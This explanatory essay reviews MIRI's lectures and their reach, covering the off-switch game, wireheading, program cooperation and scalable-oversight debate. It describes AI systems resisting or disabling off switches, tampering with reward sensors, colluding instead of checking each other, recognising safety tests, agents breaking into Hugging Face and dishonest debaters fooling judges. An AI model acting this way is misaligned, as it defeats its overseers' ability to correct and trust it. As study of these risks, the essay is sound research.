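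Researchers are still working out simple cases. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot plays against CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question for one proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). CUPOD is FairBot with the two actions swapped, so by symmetry the programs must do opposite things. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

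### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell's lecture addresses the suspend-button problem from Yudkowsky's talk. It describes a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person wants. The person has no source code for the robot to read, so the robot has to learn from what the person does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

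Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A perfectly rational person would allow the action if it was good and press the switch if it was bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If the person makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, they allow 60% of good actions and 40% of bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.

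| | Robot unsure, person never errs | Robot unsure, person errs 40% of the time | Robot certain of +10, person never errs | Robot certain of +10, person errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers | 6 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, and it loses if the person can make a mistake. In this example, the robot has a 40% chance of being wrong, so deferring beats acting only if the person errs less than 40% of the time. If the robot were 99% sure the action was good, the person would have to err less than 1% of the time.

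The robot defers because it learns something from whether the person presses the switch. If the person pressed it at random half the time, deferring would be worth 1, less than acting. *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell's slides for the lecture, contrasts this with the utility indifference from Yudkowsky's talk. A robot that expects to learn from the person has a reason to keep its switch working, which utility indifference doesn't provide.

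A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do, and the toddler has little idea when to stop it. The researchers also modelled adults who err mostly when little is at stake, and found that a robot can do well to defer to them if it is unsure enough about what to do.

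The main objection is that the result depends on how designers model the robot's uncertainty. Suppose a robot filling a cauldron is unsure how much water people want, but none of the goals it considers includes keeping the floor dry. If someone presses the switch because the workshop is flooding, the robot can only take this as evidence about the right water level. A robot that wrongly rules out −10 behaves like the certain robot in the table, and will bypass the person if it thinks they might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this kind of faulty model to future work.

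They also acknowledged that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot could find out for itself whether the action was good, it could disable the switch, investigate and then decide. In the example above, this would also be worth 6, so even a perfectly rational person would add nothing. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want isn't much use. In the simulations, uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

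Researchers still disagreed about whether learning goals from people can guarantee corrigibility in every case, according to the University of Cambridge seminar *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility*.

### Rewards as evidence

Everitt's lecture, from the same week of the colloquium, applied a similar idea to reward signals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries to get as much reward as possible. A sufficiently capable agent may find that the easiest way to do this is to interfere with the sensor that measures the reward. Researchers call this wireheading. For example, a cleaning robot might tape a picture of a clean room over its camera.

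Everitt proposed value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats the reward only as evidence about a utility function it has to learn. An agent that can tamper with the evidence might still steer itself towards believing in an easy goal, so Everitt restricted the agent's actions using its own beliefs, as MIRI's *CSRBAI talks on preference specification* (2016) explains. Roughly, the agent may only take actions after which it expects the rewards that its current beliefs about the goal would predict. If the cleaning robot believes that a dirty room deserves a reward of 0 but expects a reading of 1 once the picture is up, it may not put up the picture.

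Designers using this method don't have to list the forbidden forms of tampering. That makes it more promising than the programmers' patches in Yudkowsky's smile fable, which failed because nobody could list every bad option. But the rule depends on the agent's starting beliefs. If the agent already thinks that a picture of a clean room is as good as a clean room, the prediction and the reading will match, and the rule will let the agent put up the picture.

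### Do the results apply to trained neural networks?

These lectures are about idealised agents, and the speakers mostly wanted definitions and proofs before experiments. An obvious objection is that developers instead build AI systems by training neural networks, which don't come with an explicit list of possible goals and a probability for each. Another program also can't easily prove what a network will do from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes the strategy inside a neural network as an opaque black box, and notes that work on programs that read each other's code was limited to theory until recently.

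Critch replied that people should understand simple cases before they have to deal with complicated ones. In slides from January 2017, Critch compared MIRI's method to physics, where researchers "pull on loose threads in the edge cases of our understanding". The 2016 paper gives another precedent, Thomas Schelling's use of simple games to study nuclear deterrence at the RAND Corporation. Critch, Dennis and Russell added in 2022 that designers can't choose programs strategically if they can't predict the result of even one game between the programs.

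This defence works better for some of the lectures than for others. The off-switch game gives designers reason to worry however they build the robot, because a system that is confident in its own judgement and doubts theirs has an incentive to resist correction. Critch's theorem applies much more narrowly, because it requires code that other programs can read and reason about formally.

Duclaux and colleagues tried to relax those conditions in November 2026. They call full access to an opponent's code a strong assumption, since AI agents may only be able to query each other or know that they come from the same company. In their model, each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. If both players can always swap in a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the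 prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. They note that the same difficulty arises when AI systems can recognise a safety test.

Critch had presented cooperation as a way for agents to avoid destroying each other. Duclaux and colleagues also see it as a possible danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work might collude instead. In their experiments, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more, so the researchers suggest controlling how much these AI systems can learn about one another.

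They were partly motivated by a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational if each agent cares only about its own result. The incident makes the subject more pressing, but it isn't evidence for the theory. The experiments used programs related to FairBot, not language models, so they can't explain why OpenAI's agents helped one another.

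Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied the theory to language models by having them write the programs. The models wrote Python code to play repeated games, saw their opponents' code and revised their own. People can inspect and test such a program even if they can't understand the model that wrote it. The researchers told some models to deceive their opponents where it helped, but those models' programs didn't do much better than the programs they played against.

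The models were also fairly good at reading strategies. Given the code for 239 strategies, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly predicted 88% of the time whether a strategy would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. However, FairBot is safe from exploitation because it relies on proofs, while o4-mini relied on predictions that were sometimes wrong. Publishing a program also reveals only the decisions the model leaves to it, not what else the model might do outside the game.

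## Who watches, and has the channel spread MIRI's view?

No reliable, dated figures are available for the channel's subscribers, its total views or the views of the Stanford talk, so it is hard to say whether the channel has a large audience. MIRI gave no view count when it announced the video of the talk in December 2016. The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns that talk.

### Counting minutes instead of views

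Even an exact view count would be a poor measure of a long lecture's audience, because many viewers don't finish it. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch measured audiences in viewer-minutes instead. Chen's organisation, Manifund, funds AI safety projects, and the two wanted to know which YouTube channels were worth paying for. They multiplied each video's views by its length and by the average share of it that people watched, assuming 33% where creators didn't supply their own data.

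One of the creators they rated objected in a comment that 33% was too high for podcasts. Viewers watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video by this creator, but only 12% of the most popular podcasts.

The difference matters for lectures. If a hypothetical 90-minute talk had 100,000 views and people watched 33% of it on average, they would spend 100,000 × 90 × 0.33 = 2.97 million minutes watching. At 12%, the total would be 1.08 million. So even with a view count for the Stanford talk, total viewing time would be uncertain by a factor of nearly three unless MIRI also published its viewing data.

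For comparison, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, made a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. By December 2025, 80,000 Hours had counted 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing (84 million minutes). A 90-minute lecture would need 2.8 million views to match that viewing time if people watched 33% of it on average, and 7.8 million if they watched 12%. 80,000 Hours said it didn't have good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what they did.

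Chen and Abramovitch tried to allow for this by multiplying viewer-minutes by three scores. The first is for the audience, with a random member of the human population scoring 1 and influential viewers scoring higher. The second is for how well the video conveys its message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety. The third, from −1 to 1, is for how far the scorer agrees with the message.

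The audience score could favour a channel like MIRI's. If 2,000 people watched a lecture on cooperation between programs and each deserved a score of 50, they would count for as much as 100,000 random viewers, though nobody could check that the score was right. The third score depends even more on the person scoring. Chen and Abramovitch describe someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and might score a video calling for a pause in AI at only 0.5. That person would probably score MIRI's 2016 lectures above its current campaign.

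The underlying data also contained errors. The creator who objected to the 33% pointed out that a Future of Life Institute podcast had been credited with 17 million views, the total for the institute's whole channel, when the podcast itself had about 1 million. Correcting the figures for the creator's own channel raised its result from 18 to 389 adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

### Reuse and influence

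The Stanford talk's influence is clearer in other people's material. Soares reused its cauldron and suspend button examples in his 2017 Google talk, explaining them to a new audience. Because this was MIRI repeating its own examples, it doesn't show that outsiders adopted them.

Outsiders have used the talk too. *Why is AI alignment a hard problem?*, a page on a question-and-answer site, takes its three sources of difficulty from a talk by Yudkowsky. The page doesn't name the talk, but the comparison with rockets and the quoted warning that an algorithm may break in new ways when run "at a smarter-than-human level" both come from the Stanford lecture. The page presents this as Yudkowsky's opinion and first notes that researchers disagree about how hard alignment is.

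The podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* included the Stanford talk in its notes for an episode of more than three hours that covered whether an AI would try to end humanity. A copy of the notes on Upcarta, a site that collects links, lists the talk as further reading next to an essay called *The Power of Intelligence*. Only people already curious about the subject are likely to reach a reading list after three hours of conversation, and the notes don't show how many people followed the link.

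It is much harder to show that the talk changed anyone's mind. A person who worries about instrumental convergence may have learned of it from Yudkowsky's lecture or from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had explained it two years earlier. The best evidence would be statements from viewers that the video affected them.

When Abramovitch asked people whom they thought of as AI safety communicators, nearly all of them named Miles first, and a few said his videos were part of the reason they had careers in the field. These were mostly casual conversations, and people answering that question are unlikely to name an institute that posts recorded lectures. The article's text doesn't mention MIRI, so it can't show whether MIRI's recordings had a similar effect on a smaller group.

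### Where MIRI finds its audience now

MIRI now reaches most of its audience through other people's channels. In its December 2025 appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) said that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had received millions of views. Its favourites included conversations with the YouTuber Hank Green, the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein and Sam Harris. The appeal doesn't mention MIRI's own YouTube channel.

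MIRI claims that the interviews have had millions of views, but gives no breakdown by outlet. It also wrote that "millions have now viewed" them, which is a stronger claim because it is about people, and one person who watches three interviews adds three views.

Most of the interviews promoted the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in the US Congress in January 2026. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had told it the book affected their thinking. That is better evidence of influence than a view count, but it is second-hand, and MIRI was raising money.

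MIRI planned to produce less new content in 2026 and to use its existing library to support others who were warning their own audiences. It had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach. It also wanted to hire someone to measure which kinds of communication and which arguments were working, so it evidently had an incomplete picture of its own influence.

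Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated explainers, soon provided an example of the planned approach by releasing a video inspired by the book's tenth chapter, on why alignment is so difficult. The last part of the Stanford talk covers much the same subject, but Rational Animations has professional animators and had received about $4.4 million in grants by the time Chen and Abramovitch compared channels.

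MIRI continued to produce its own media. Its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a news and commentary outlet that publishes seven days a week, with daily digests and a podcast version. The outlet covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who come for the wider news will be more willing to consider its view of the long-term danger. The YouTube channel takes almost the opposite approach, since a lecture on Löb's theorem attracts people who already care about the problem.

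The same announcement mentions a survey of the audience's views on existential risk from AI, taken before and after a book talk that Soares gave at Harvard. MIRI wrote that the talk "made waves" according to the survey, but gave no sample size, questions or results. A survey like this could show that a talk shifts opinion, and there is no such evidence for the recordings. It would need a later follow-up to show that the change lasted, and people who choose to attend a book talk may be easier to persuade than most. MIRI also reported that a clip from the event went viral on TikTok, and viewers of that short excerpt may have reacted quite differently from people in the room.

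Some of the recent attention has little to do with MIRI's own efforts. Soares's warnings have reached a wider audience since September 2026, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). That month the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Shortly before resigning, Coxon had contacted Soares, who suggested organising colleagues instead of quitting. Soares later said he was glad Coxon had ignored the advice.

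The news outlet Zeteo responded to similar warnings that month with two opposing essays. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) argued that the threat was real, and the technology critic Paris Marx wrote the sceptical reply. Events had made editors want someone to put MIRI's case. MIRI's years of lectures and writing may have helped make Soares the obvious person to ask, but nobody has shown that the channel contributed.

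### From open problems to a halt

MIRI also used to want something different from its audience. According to its title, the Stanford talk would explain where to start, and MIRI's slides have a section listing alignment subproblems, so a persuaded listener left with problems to work on.

*The Problem*, MIRI's current introduction to the subject, describes the view of MIRI's research scientists that smarter-than-human AI would bring an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrived this decade. Bensinger and colleagues (2025) reposted the document on LessWrong, with Yudkowsky and Soares among the authors. Its list of key points ends with the claim that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert the catastrophe.

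MIRI said in the 2025 appeal that it stopped focusing on technical research around 2022. Its governance researchers have since drafted an international agreement to stop the AI race, and MIRI has called for a global halt in the Washington newspaper *The Hill*.

Soares was blunter in the podcast interview that Gioino reported. He said that with an unlimited budget he would buy the supply chain for AI chips and cut off everyone's access. He said he could also imagine supporting air strikes on data centres in Canada if those centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence.

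If the channel is spreading MIRI's view, it is mostly spreading the view MIRI held in 2016. For example, someone who watches the Stanford talk today and decides to work on the suspend-button problem is following advice that MIRI no longer puts first.

Clara Collier made nearly the opposite complaint in the magazine *Asterisk*, that MIRI had failed to change its case when deep learning arrived. Current AI systems depend on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A MIRI employee replied on the EA Forum that the case had never depended on which kind of AI system developers build.

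The reply works for orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which are claims about capable agents in general, but less well for the rest. The cauldron robot floods the workshop because people wrote down an incomplete utility function, and nobody writes a utility function for a language model. MIRI now stresses that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", meaning that developers train them without directly choosing the goals that result. The book's central warning also concerns AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques". So part of MIRI's case does depend on how people build AI, and MIRI has updated that part.

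Collier's complaint is stronger as a point about evidence. An argument that applies equally to every architecture can't gain much support from experience with one of them. To use the behaviour of trained models as evidence, MIRI has to explain why training in particular would produce dangerous goals.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an AI alignment conference. Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before he co-founded Resolution, which researches how to align superintelligence. *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight* (gustaf, 2026) links to a YouTube recording with repaired sound but doesn't identify the channel, so it is unclear whether MIRI hosts it.

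The two began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject. The listener held a hand low for slight disagreement and high for strong disagreement. Irving raised a hand high when Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, was "beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything close to them.

Irving is not an optimist, however. He told 80,000 Hours that the basic story of instrumental convergence was right and that AI development should already have slowed down. He also doubts that good behaviour in today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. Yudkowsky's worry about testing appeared on a small scale in Sparrow, a model Irving worked on at DeepMind, which was trained to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely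 but would write racist poems.

The disagreement is about what people can still do. Irving thinks the leading companies' plans could work, though he calls them "very dicey". The companies train a model to have a good character, monitor it closely and use scalable oversight, in which AI systems help supervise increasingly capable AI systems. Irving wants to find the weaknesses in these methods before superintelligence exists. Researchers at Resolution would write mathematical models of how the training might fail, design small experiments that reproduce the failures, and tell the companies which methods avoid them.

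One of the failures on Irving's list came from experiments with people. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had pairs of people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the solutions. The honest debater was supposed to usually win by exposing the other's mistakes. Barnes fixed several early problems with the rules, but the dishonest debater could still win by making a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point to it.

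AI debaters could defeat a human judge in the same way. Irving said nobody had a good solution, and researchers couldn't yet prove that scalable oversight would work even in a simplified mathematical setting. These admissions make Yudkowsky's pessimism easier to understand, but they don't settle the argument. Irving's case depends on whether a few years of focused work could remove such obstacles, and he has called for a slowdown partly to allow time for that work.
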